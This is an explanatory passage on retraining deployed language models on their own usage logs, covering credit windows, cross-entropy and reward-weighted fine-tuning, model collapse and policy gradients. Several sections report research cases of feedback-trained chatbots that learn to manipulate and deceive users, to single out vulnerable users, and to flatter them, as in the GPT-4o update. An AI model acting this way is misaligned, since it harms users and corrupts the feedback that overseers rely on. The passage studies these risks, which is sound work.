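# Supervised and policy-gradient training on the logs of a deployed AI model

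## Retraining a deployed model on its own logs

Companies that run AI models for the public keep records of how people use them. A chatbot's logs contain what users typed, what the model replied and often some sign of whether the user liked the reply, such as a click on a thumbs-up button or an annoyed second message. Retraining on logs means using these records to train the next version of the model, which then serves the same public and produces more records. Search engines, advertising systems and news recommenders were retrained this way before chatbots were. Language-model companies have reasons to do the same. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that feedback from users is free, while annotators cost money, and that satisfied users are good for business.

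A model that trains on its own logs helps produce its own training data, unlike a photo classifier, whose training photographs exist whatever it does. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is about. This influence can make a prediction look right or make it wrong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives an example of each. Users click on whatever a recommender ranks highly, which makes the ranking look right, while a traffic forecast sends drivers onto the recommended road until they jam it.

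### One round

Suppose that many users ask a chatbot how to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet. The model suggests a formula (answer A) with probability 0.7 and a menu command (answer B) with probability 0.3. Users can click a button to accept the answer they get, and they accept A 40% of the time and B 80% of the time. The company does not know these acceptance rates in advance and can only estimate them from users' clicks.

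For an input x, here the question, the model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y, and the serving software samples one output from this distribution. In the example, π(A|x) = 0.7 and π(B|x) = 0.3. A *policy* is a model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Its parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model's output is a text made of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it.

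The company's servers then write a record of the exchange, and the stored records make up the *log*. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, a paper about learning from the logs of systems such as search engines and ad servers, put four things in each record: the input, the output, the feedback, and the probability with which the system chose that output. Companies can easily leave out the probability, because nobody needs it to read the conversation afterwards, but any later attempt to reuse the log for a different model depends on it. The model version that produced the outputs in a log is that log's *logging policy*. For 1,000 spreadsheet questions, the log of the example contains on average:

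| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the record | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Times given | 700 | 300 |
| Times accepted | 280 | 240 |
| Times rejected | 420 | 60 |

Users accepted 520 of the 1,000 answers. Had the model always given B, they would have accepted about 800.

A single record doesn't directly give that second number, because each user saw only one answer and the log has no feedback on the other. As a result, Swaminathan and Joachims describe the log as biased, because answers that the logging policy favoured take up more of it, and incomplete, because feedback on all other answers is missing. In ordinary supervised learning, the data include the correct output for each input, so any other output can be scored against it, whereas a log contains only the output that the model gave and one user's reaction.

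Feedback comes in many forms, so the company converts it into a number for training, called the *reward* of the output. In the example, the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The conversion is usually harder than this. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) works with logs in which the only feedback is the user's next message, and warns that one message can imply several changes, each right for a different kind of task, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. Companies also combine rewards from several sources. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT to the signals already in use.

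A training job now changes the parameters. It does so in *gradient steps*, each of which takes a batch of records, computes from them a direction g in the space of parameters, and moves a short way along it:

θ ← θ + η g

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Updates differ in how they compute g. Cross-entropy fine-tuning chooses outputs from the log and raises their probability. A policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of each output according to its reward. A training job usually takes many steps on the same log, so from the second step onwards the model being trained differs from the logging policy.

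The company tests the new version and deploys it, and the new version's answers fill the next log. One cycle of deploying a model, collecting its log and training the next version on it is a *round*. If π₁ is the policy deployed in round 1, training on the first log gives π₂, which is the logging policy of the second log, and so on. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports rounds of about five hours at the coding-tool company Cursor. Rounds can also be much longer. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT over the year to May 2025.

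Some researchers expect gains to compound when a deployed model is repeatedly retrained on its own logs. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes redeploying the model after every round of training, describes a cycle in which better models produce better records, which in turn produce better models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained on a fixed set of user conversations and found gains over strong baselines. It predicts that a continually updated model would gain much more, but its experiments did not test this. Repeated retraining can also make a model worse. Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained a chatbot on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels for its latest conversations. In settings where the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few iterations, although it started from a model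 with safety training.

### Which later events count

The *credit window* of an output is the stretch of later events whose rewards the training job counts towards that output. The company chooses how long it is. In the spreadsheet example the window is as short as possible, because only the button for an answer counts towards that answer. A company could instead count everything the user accepts in the rest of the conversation, or during the following month.

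The choice of window matters because training can reward an output only for effects that fall inside it. Those effects can include changes in what the user does. In one of the environments that Williams and colleagues built, a user asks a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and acts after it answers. The outcome affects the user's ratings later in the same short conversation, and the simulation makes harmful choices pleasant in the short run. Because those later ratings counted, training taught the chatbot to leave out the drawbacks, which raised the share of users who went ahead.

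Long windows are hard to build. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, studied the ads shown beside Bing's search results. They judged it relatively easy to model together all the pages a user sees in a thirty-minute session, but practically impossible to do so for several weeks of pages. Yet users lose patience with bad ads over weeks. Each page slightly raises or lowers a user's satisfaction, and the total effect becomes measurable only later.

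### Two channels from today's outputs to tomorrow's data

Today's outputs reach tomorrow's training data by two routes, one through the users and one through the training job.

Through the *input channel*, a model's outputs affect its later logs by changing who uses it and what they ask. Someone who gets a wrong figure from a chatbot while doing a tax return may take next year's tax questions to an accountant, and those questions never enter the log. Bottou and colleagues describe the same effect in advertising, where too many irrelevant ads teach users to ignore ads or drive them to a competitor. Outputs can also change the people who keep using the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), named for the general phenomenon of a system shifting its own data, separates a change in who uses a system from a change in what its users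 want. Its example of the second is a fake news story, which seems more accurate to people who have already come across it and so presumably interests them more the next time.

Most methods for learning from logs assume that a model's answers do not affect what users ask later. Swaminathan and Joachims, for example, assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution. Bottou and colleagues state a similar assumption explicitly and call it the isolation assumption. They treat each page as an independent trial whose outcome does not affect the others. They add that this holds only up to a point, and they advise anyone who relies on it to measure proxies for user satisfaction alongside revenue, because a system can easily raise revenue at users' expense.

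The *weight channel* runs through the training job. Suppose a model opens most of the emails it drafts with "I hope this finds you well", and the company trains the next version on drafts that users sent without editing. The next version then learns how to begin an email largely from the old version's habit, even though the users have not changed. In the spreadsheet example, 700 of the 1,000 logged answers are A, so the next model learns about this question from text that is mostly A. Whether the share of A then rises, falls or stays the same depends on the update.

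Researchers disagree about what happens when a model is retrained on its own logs over many rounds. Hardt cites some work in which models trained repeatedly on generated text lose variety or degenerate, and other work in which a supply of real data keeps the process stable. His own results support stability under the conditions he states.

Keeping a model's outputs out of the training set closes the weight channel but not the input channel. Even if the company never retrains the model, the model changes what users ask. If the company later trains another model on those questions, with answers written by hand, the data will still reflect the old model's influence.

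### Influence without reward

A deployed model influences its future data whether or not anyone designed it to. That alone does not mean that training pushes the model towards outputs with a particular influence. An example in Hardt's paper shows the difference.

A video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with long predicted times more prominently, so a higher prediction increases watch time. If the platform deploys prediction h, the average watch time is αf* + βh, where f* is a fixed measure of the video's quality, α is the weight of quality and β is the strength of the prediction's own effect. Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5 and the first prediction is zero. The average watch time in the first log is f*, so the platform refits its prediction to f*. With repeated refitting, the average rises to 1.5f* in the next log and 1.75f* in the one after, and it approaches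 2f*. At that point refitting changes nothing, and Perdomo and colleagues call the prediction *performatively stable*. The prediction's own effect accounts for half of the final watch time, yet each refit only minimized squared error on the current log. The training objective did not reward longer watching or take into account how a prediction would affect later data.

In the spreadsheet example, suppose users who receive answer B come back the following week with twice as many questions, while the acceptance rates stay at 40% and 80%. Answer B then has more influence on next week's log. The update rewards that influence only if the gradient step towards B is larger because those users return. The extra questions appear in next week's log either way, and users accept or reject the answers to them. But with a one-answer credit window, those rewards go to next week's answers and not to the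 B that brought the users back.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not come to show it more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had. If a company scores a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, and some users are easier to predict than others, driving away the harder ones would raise the score, so the incentive is present. It stays hidden if the algorithm gets no information about how its recommendations affect who comes back. Driving those users away would still raise the score, though, and a change in the training procedure can expose the incentive.

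We can conclude little about what training favours from the fact that a model shapes its own future data. Whether training makes an output more probable because of its effect on later data depends on the update, the logs it is computed on, and the credit window.

Some people who run such systems want training to count the model's influence on users' later behaviour. Bottou and colleagues note that a publisher of search ads has to weigh the revenue from the current page against revenue that depends on keeping users and advertisers satisfied. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days because the model had become flattering and too ready to agree. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. On that view, an update based only on the next click misses most of what makes an assistant useful.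 Others want the influence left out, since one way to get better feedback next month is to make users easier to please. Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the trained chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Language models played the users, so the result shows what training can find when such users exist, but not how many do. The two aims conflict in practice because a longer credit window rewards a user's lasting satisfaction and a user's growing dependence through the same number. Leaving the influence out does not protect users from change either. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system without an incentive to alter people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them, and they often prefer the former, since people also change their minds because of good arguments.

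## Fine-tuning on logged outputs with cross-entropy

The simplest way to train on a log is to treat its outputs as examples to imitate. The company collects N pairs of an input x and an output y and adjusts the parameters θ so that those outputs become more probable. Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average negative log-probability of the outputs:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

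An answer to which the model gives probability 0.7 adds 0.36 to the sum, and an answer with probability 0.3 adds 1.20. For a text, log π(y|x) is itself a sum over tokens, so training raises the probability of each token given everything before it. A gradient step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The vector ∇ log π(y|x), called the *score term* of y, is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. The update is the average score term over the training set, with every record weighted equally.

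### When the expected update is zero

Suppose the company keeps every logged output and the serving software drew each one from exactly the probabilities π(y|x). Training starts from the parameters of the logging policy. For any input x, the expected score term is then

Σ_y π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The last holds because the probabilities sum to 1 for all parameter values. The proof doesn't depend on what users ask or whether the answers are good.

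The spreadsheet example shows the cancellation. Suppose a single parameter s, the log-odds of B against A, controls how the model answers that question. The score term is 1 − π(B) = 0.7 for B and −π(B) = −0.3 for A. The score terms of the 300 B records sum to 300 × 0.7 = 210, and those of the 700 A records sum to 700 × (−0.3) = −210.

If B makes up a share q of the training set, the average push on s is q − π(B), so training raises or lowers the probability of B until it equals q. The same is true of whole distributions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) relies in its proofs on the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution equals the data's. Fitting *to convergence* means training until the two distributions match.

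Under these conditions every policy is performatively stable, including bad ones. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer 70% of the time will, on average, still do so after training. If the company starts training from an older checkpoint instead of the deployed weights, the gradient is no longer zero, but training only moves the older checkpoint towards the deployed model.

### What does move the model

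Training changes the model when an output's share of the training set differs from the probability the model gives it. A common cause is that serving software often samples at a *temperature* T other than 1, raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, it squares A's probability of 0.7 and B's of 0.3 to get 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. About 84% of the logged outputs are then A, and a model trained on them to convergence gives A that probability. If this repeats with T still at 0.5, A makes up 97% of the second log and 99.9% of the third, even though users accept B twice as often.

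In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied similar loops in image classification, visual role-labelling and language generation. They found that models amplified biases less when their outputs behaved like samples from their training data.

Changing the temperature can also improve a model. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asked each of six models for one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. It removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, ran no tests on the rest, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions with cross-entropy. On a coding benchmark, Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from solving 42.4% of the problems to 55.3%, and the other five gained 2.1 to 7.5 points.

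Part of this result fits the arithmetic above. Training a model on samples drawn at temperature T₁ and then sampling from it at T₂ is the same as sampling the original model at T₁ × T₂, and in runs that changed only the temperature, that product largely determined the score. But if the fit were perfect, the original model could match the trained one with other decoder settings, and changing the original model's temperature moved its score only between 41.3% and 43.5%. Zhang and colleagues also sampled with truncation, which discards improbable tokens. They argue that training on such samples removes wrong tokens where only one token is right and keeps variety where several would work, which no single temperature can do. They describe one round of training, so the gain may not carry over to repeated rounds.

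A finite log also moves the model, because the update is zero only in expectation. Among 1,000 answers, the number of Bs typically differs from 300 by about 14, and a model fitted to convergence reproduces that difference. Rare outputs can disappear altogether. An output with probability 0.01 has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being missing from 100 samples. If the policy is a plain table of probabilities, the missing output then has probability zero and can never come back. A neural network may still give it some probability, because it generalises from similar texts.

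These chance movements add up over rounds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a table of probabilities, repeatedly refitted exactly to its own samples, ends up with a single output. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so the spreadsheet assistant would end up giving only A in 70% of runs and only B in the other 30%. The average over runs stays at 0.7 and 0.3, as the zero expected gradient implies, even though each run moves away from those values. The process is slow when logs are large. With 1,000 samples a round, the expected product π(A)π(B), which measures the remaining variety, takes about 700 rounds to halve. Any systematic error acts faster, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation speeds up the loss.

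People and software also change the data between the log and the training job. If users rewrite 100 of the 700 A answers into B and the company trains on the final texts, B's share rises to 0.4, and training moves the model's probability of B toward that value. A filter that drops long answers, duplicates or conversations with complaints also changes the model's behaviour, even if nobody intended it to.

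### Training on accepted answers only

The most obvious filter for a company with an accept button is to keep the accepted answers and drop the others. In the spreadsheet log this leaves 280 A answers and 240 B answers, so B's share is 240/520, or 0.46. If a(x,y) is the probability that a user accepts answer y to input x, fitting to convergence gives

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) a(x,y) / ā(x)

where π₀ is the logging policy and ā(x) is its average acceptance rate on x. Each round multiplies the odds of B by the ratio of the acceptance rates, here 0.8/0.4 = 2. With a new log in each round:

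| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Share of answers accepted | 52% | 58% | 65% | 71% | 75% |

Because the speed depends on the ratio of the acceptance rates, rates of 1% and 2% would move the model as fast as any other pair with the same ratio, though the company would need a far larger log to distinguish the difference from noise. With rates of 80% and 88%, doubling the odds would take about seven rounds.

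The filter also shifts training toward questions that the model already answers well, since these supply many accepted answers and questions that it nearly always fails supply hardly any. This does no harm when the model is a table of probabilities, because it fits each question separately. But a neural network shares its parameters among all questions, so it will fit the easy ones more closely.

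Picking a favourite has much the same effect as clicking a button. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse the case where an image generator shows a user K pictures and the user keeps one. They assume that a picture with reward r wins with a probability proportional to eʳ. When K is large, a round of retraining on the winners multiplies each picture's probability by eʳ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the company trains only on winners, the expected value of eʳ rises in every round by an amount proportional to its variance, until the model produces only pictures with the highest reward. The model thus learns the users' taste, including its biases, without an explicit reward function. The same reweighting that improves quality also removes variety, which suits a question with one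 good answer but is bad for an image generator.

Mixing a fixed set of reference data into each training set limits this effect. Suppose half of each training set is older data in which B has a share of 0.3, and the other half is newly accepted answers. B's probability then stops rising at about 0.47. The reference data keep the model from drifting all the way towards whatever users click on, but they also keep it well short of always giving the answer that most users want. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that, with reference data in every round, the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference distribution and its expected eʳ still ends up higher than at the start.

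### Weighting outputs by their reward

Ratings are often finer than accept or reject. *Reward-weighted fine-tuning* keeps every output and multiplies its term in the loss by its reward r, so that training maximises

J(θ) = E[ r(x,y) log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from the logging policy π₀

Accepted-only training is the case where r is 1 or 0. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for positive rewards, fitting to convergence makes an output's new probability its old probability times its expected reward, divided by the average reward. It also proves that the average reward never falls from one round to the next and that the process converges to an optimal policy. The proof assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, which a neural network only approximates, and exact expected rewards rather than estimates from a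 finite log.

A single round does not maximise the expected reward, however. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, show what it does maximise. The expected reward of a new policy π can be written as an average over the old log, and the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u then gives

E_π[r] = E_π₀[ r · π/π₀ ] ≥ E_π₀[ r · (1 + log(π/π₀)) ]

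The right-hand side is J plus a constant, so reward-weighted fine-tuning raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides are equal when π = π₀, so any policy with a higher bound than π₀ also has a higher expected reward.

The bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the one that produced the log. At the start of the spreadsheet example, the bound and the true acceptance rate are both 0.52. When the probability of B reaches 0.46, the bound peaks at 0.55, while the true rate is 0.58. Always answering B would give the best available acceptance rate, 0.80, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity, because the log contains accepted A answers and the policy gives them probability zero. The objective therefore favors policies that keep giving probability to every output that earned reward under the old policy, which makes the update conservative and explains why B needs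 several rounds to dominate.

The result also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If the company adds 1 to every reward, users still prefer the same answer, but the odds of B rise by a factor of 1.8/1.4 per round instead of 2, and B's probability goes from 0.30 to only 0.36. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also tested a version that subtracts the average reward for each input and divides by the standard deviation. Outputs with below-average reward then get negative weights, so training directly lowers their probability, which accepted-only training never does. However, the lower bound no longer holds. In the spreadsheet example, the weighted loss would have no minimum, because training could keep lowering it by pushing A's probability towards zero. The size and number of the gradient steps would then determine how far the model moves.

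The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that worked through quiz, database and maths problems in three-step simulated conversations, with a language model grading each conversation. One baseline was fine-tuned on only the best-rated conversations. The standardised version had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it reached 80% when the model had to write out its reasoning, against 70% for the best-rated-only baseline. Without written reasoning, the baseline was slightly ahead, at 80% against 78%. On the database task, both reward-weighted versions raised accuracy from 20% to 65% but scored lower than the untrained model on the grade used as their reward (about 4.9 against 5.65 out of 10). The lower bound's theoretical guarantee therefore did not carry over to that task, with 500 tasks and a neural network.

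### Repeated rounds and model collapse

The best-known warning about training on a model's own outputs comes from Shumailov and colleagues, who describe *model collapse*, in which successive models, each trained on the previous one's outputs, first lose rare cases and later resemble the original data less and less. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several rounds. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each training set kept 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

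They had expected small changes, because training a model on text it generated usually produces very small gradients. Individual gradients need not be small, as the score term of 0.7 for B shows, but they cancel on average if the text is a fair sample. The text in this experiment was not a fair sample, because the software produced it with beam search. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it overrepresents the phrases the model makes most likely, much as a low temperature does.

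Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues against the popular account of model collapse, interpret the same experiment differently. The test error rose, then fell, and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which they do not count as runaway growth. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, unlimited growth of error, and the loss of rare cases, so two groups could disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. Their main objection is that many of the experiments discard all earlier data in each round, which they think AI companies do not do, but they do take the loss of rare cases seriously.

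Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) had tested that objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of stories as large as the original. One series of models trained only on the newest set (replacement), and the other trained on the original and all later sets (accumulation). For the smallest model, the loss on held-out original stories started at 1.82. With replacement it rose to 2.39 by the fourth round and 2.91 by the tenth, while with accumulation it fell slightly, to 1.74 by the fourth. Generating the stories at temperature 0.3 raised the tenth-round loss with replacement to 9.85.

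A larger training set made up only of new synthetic stories did not stop the rise, so the benefit came from keeping the old data and not just from having more. Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain this with a linear regression model, in which the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error when data accumulates. Accumulation worked less well on images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

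A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues that found this for a model trained on accumulated synthetic data. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the accumulation results, because a model's error can stay bounded over many rounds and still stop falling as the company adds data.

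The source of the synthetic data matters too. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's outputs, and finds that a model collapses if its data can be traced back to a model without a stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that generated the data had a stable source. A company that retrains only on its own recent logs has no such source.

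Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that reusing a random seed can cause rapid collapse. They ran eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters through repeated rounds of generating texts, filtering them and fine-tuning. When every request in every round used the same seed, the share of four-word sequences in one model's output that were distinct fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. When each request had its own seed, the share stayed above 0.99. A shared seed gives every request the same random draws, so unrelated texts tend to contain the same words at the same positions. Training makes those words more probable, and the same draws in the next round favour them again. After three rounds a single phrase appeared in nearly every text.

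In the first round, before any training, each text was a fair sample on its own, so tests on single outputs would have missed the fault. Once a model had trained on texts generated from those random draws, reusing the draws no longer gave fair samples even one at a time. The proof that the expected gradient is zero applies to an average over many random draws, but here thousands of texts shared one set. Live chats would have this problem only if the serving software used the same seed for all users, but a company could easily cause it by regenerating answers to logged questions in a single batch.

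Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three rounds while their variety scores stayed high, and the other five drifted slowly. Liu and Han also excluded improbable tokens and penalised repetition during generation, so the conditions for a zero expected update did not hold in their runs either. The practical lesson for a company that trains on logs is to keep the older data, record the exact sampling settings, and measure coherence as well as variety.

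### What the loss leaves out

The loss depends on the text y but not on where it came from. If a user writes a reply by hand and the model produces the same reply word for word, the two records have the same gradient. Feedback can affect training only through which records are included and how they are weighted. In accepted-only training, the 420 rejected A answers have no effect.

The loss also cannot separate how good an answer is from how often the logging policy gave it. Suppose the first model had given B only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, users would accept 380 of the 950 As and 40 of the 50 Bs. The next model, trained on the accepted answers, would give B less than 10% of the time, even though users accept B twice as often as A. The log may include the probability with which the software chose each answer, but the cross-entropy loss does not use it.

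An accepted answer counts the same whether it brings the user back next week or drives the user away, unless the company builds later outcomes into the example weights. The gradient also treats the training set as fixed, although the trained model will produce the outputs in the next one.

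## Policy gradients on logs from the current model

Fine-tuning on accepted answers raises the acceptance rate indirectly, by imitating answers that users liked. A policy gradient starts from the average reward and follows the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σₓ ρ(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y)

where ρ(x) is the share of requests that consist of input x, and r(x,y) is the average reward for answering x with y. For the spreadsheet question, J is the acceptance rate, 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52.

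The company has no formula for r, because r depends on what users do. It could change one parameter slightly, deploy the model, measure the acceptance rate and repeat this for each parameter, but a language model has billions of parameters. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) calls this approach prohibitively inefficient for most problems, even in simulation. A policy gradient uses a single log to estimate the direction in which to change all the parameters.

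### Deriving the update

Changing θ changes the probability of each answer but not what users think of that answer, so only π needs differentiating. The identity ∇π = π ∇ log π, which also underlies the proof that the cross-entropy update has zero expectation, then gives

∇J = Σₓ ρ(x) Σ_y r(x,y) ∇π(y|x) = Σₓ ρ(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x) = E[ r(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The last expression is an average over inputs that users send and outputs that the model samples, which is what a log from the current model contains. The training job can therefore estimate the gradient from N records:

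g = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The policy-gradient update is the cross-entropy update with each record's score term multiplied by its reward. The company needs rewards only for the logged outputs, and a reward can be as crude as a click.

Ronald Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the average of such updates equals the learning rate times the gradient of the expected reward. He named these algorithms REINFORCE. He had no general theory of convergence, so his proof doesn't establish where repeated updates end up.

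Like most work on learning from logs, his proof assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, so it can treat ρ(x) as a constant. If the model's answers change what users ask, ρ also depends on θ, and the formula omits the part of the gradient that comes from ρ.

When the output is a text, the same reward multiplies the score term of every token. If a user rejects a 200-word reply because of one wrong figure, the update lowers the probability of all its words, including the correct ones. The correct words recover as they appear in accepted replies, but this takes a lot of data. Some methods train an additional model to estimate the value of each token. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods without such a model give every token the same credit.

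### Why "likelihood ratio"

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists the score function estimator, the likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE as names for the method. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* traces it to work on simulation in the 1960s. The score term equals ∇π/π, the gradient of a probability divided by that probability.

A small numerical step makes the ratio visible. Let s be the log-odds of B against A, as before, and raise it by 0.1. B's probability goes from 0.300 to 0.321, or 1.071 times its old value, and A's falls to 0.969 times its old value. Multiplying each logged reward by the ratio for its answer estimates the acceptance rate that the changed model would have:

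0.7 × 0.4 × 0.969 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 1.071 = 0.5286

The estimate exceeds 0.52 by 0.0086, a slope of 0.086 per unit of s. As the step shrinks, the slope approaches the exact gradient, 0.084. The ratio of new to old probability is an importance weight, so the policy gradient is the limit of the importance-weighted estimate's slope as the new policy approaches the old one.

### Baselines

Training code usually subtracts a number b, called a *baseline*, from each reward:

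g = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The score terms of the model's own outputs average to zero, so subtracting a baseline b times the score term leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This holds for any b that does not depend on the sampled output, even if b depends on the input.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes individual updates less erratic. Suppose an automatic grader gave every A a reward of 0.4 and every B a reward of 0.8. Without a baseline, each sampled A moves s by 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.12, away from the better answer, and each sampled B moves it by +0.56. The average move is +0.084, but 70% of moves go the wrong way. With a baseline of 0.52, each A moves s by +0.036 and each B by +0.196, so every sample moves the model towards B. Williams shows that any baseline between the two rewards has this effect. Without a baseline, positive rewards produce a biased random walk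 that can end at the worse answer.

With clicks instead of fixed grades, some updates still go in the wrong direction. In the spreadsheet log, using the average reward of 0.52 as the baseline cuts the variance of a single record's contribution from 0.136 to 0.044, so the company needs about a third as many records for the same precision. A baseline of 0.68 gives the lowest variance in this example, but it is only slightly lower, at 0.039. Williams mentions simulations by Dayan that also found a slight advantage for the minimum-variance baseline.

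The simplest baselines are the average reward over the batch or a moving average. Another common choice, according to Lambert, is to sample several answers to the same prompt and use the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. This is seldom possible with live logs, because a user normally sees only one answer to a question. The company then needs a moving average or a model that predicts the reward from the input.

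### The same first step as accepted-only fine-tuning

In a language model, the *logit* of an output is the number from which the software computes its probability. The gradient of J with respect to the logit of y is π(y|x) (r(x,y) − J), where J is the average reward on that input. For B this is

0.3 × (0.8 − 0.52) = 0.084

Averaging over the log gives the same gradient. The 240 accepted B answers each have a score term of 0.7, so they add 240 × 0.7 = 168. The 280 accepted A answers each have a score term of −0.3, so they add 280 × (−0.3) = −84. Rejected answers have reward 0 and add nothing. The total is 84, and dividing by the 1,000 records gives 0.084.

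Accepted-only fine-tuning sums the same score terms over the same 520 accepted answers, so its total is also 84. Dividing by 520 instead of 1,000 gives 0.16. The policy gradient is therefore 0.52 times the accepted-only gradient. The first updates have the same direction and differ only in length, which the learning rate can offset. Williams had already included the case of 0/1 rewards without a baseline in this family, as an older rule called reward-inaction, which changes the model after a success and does nothing after a failure.

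Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, argue that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on outputs the model itself generated.

With many different questions, the equality depends on how the company averages. If it pools all accepted answers in one training set, the scale factor is the same for every question and the direction is unchanged. If it averages the accepted answers to each question separately and then averages over questions, a question with acceptance rate p gets a weight of 1/p. Davis and Recht show that the update then follows the gradient of log p instead of p. GRPO, a policy-gradient method popular for training models to reason, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so weights questions in yet another way. With many sampled answers per question, the weights are:

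| Acceptance rate of the question | 5% | 52% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Accepted answers averaged per question | 20 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the weight 1/p because it directs training towards hard questions. Its method, MaxRL, beat GRPO and plain policy gradients in every setting tested, and on maths problems with a perfect checker it used extra samples at test time up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO. Davis and Recht had earlier seen no reason to prefer any of these weights to a constant one, since a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same best policy under all of them.

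The dispute matters less for training on logs, because a live log usually contains one answer per question. With N sampled answers to a question whose acceptance rate is p, the MaxRL estimate has an expected weight of (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p. At a 5% acceptance rate, eight answers give a weight of 6.7 instead of 20. A single answer gives exactly 1 at any acceptance rate, so averaging per question changes nothing. To put extra weight on hard questions, the company would have to sample more answers to them and score those answers without users. It would also have to be confident in the scores, because a question with a 5% acceptance rate may be one where most clicks are mistakes.

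### What differs after the first step

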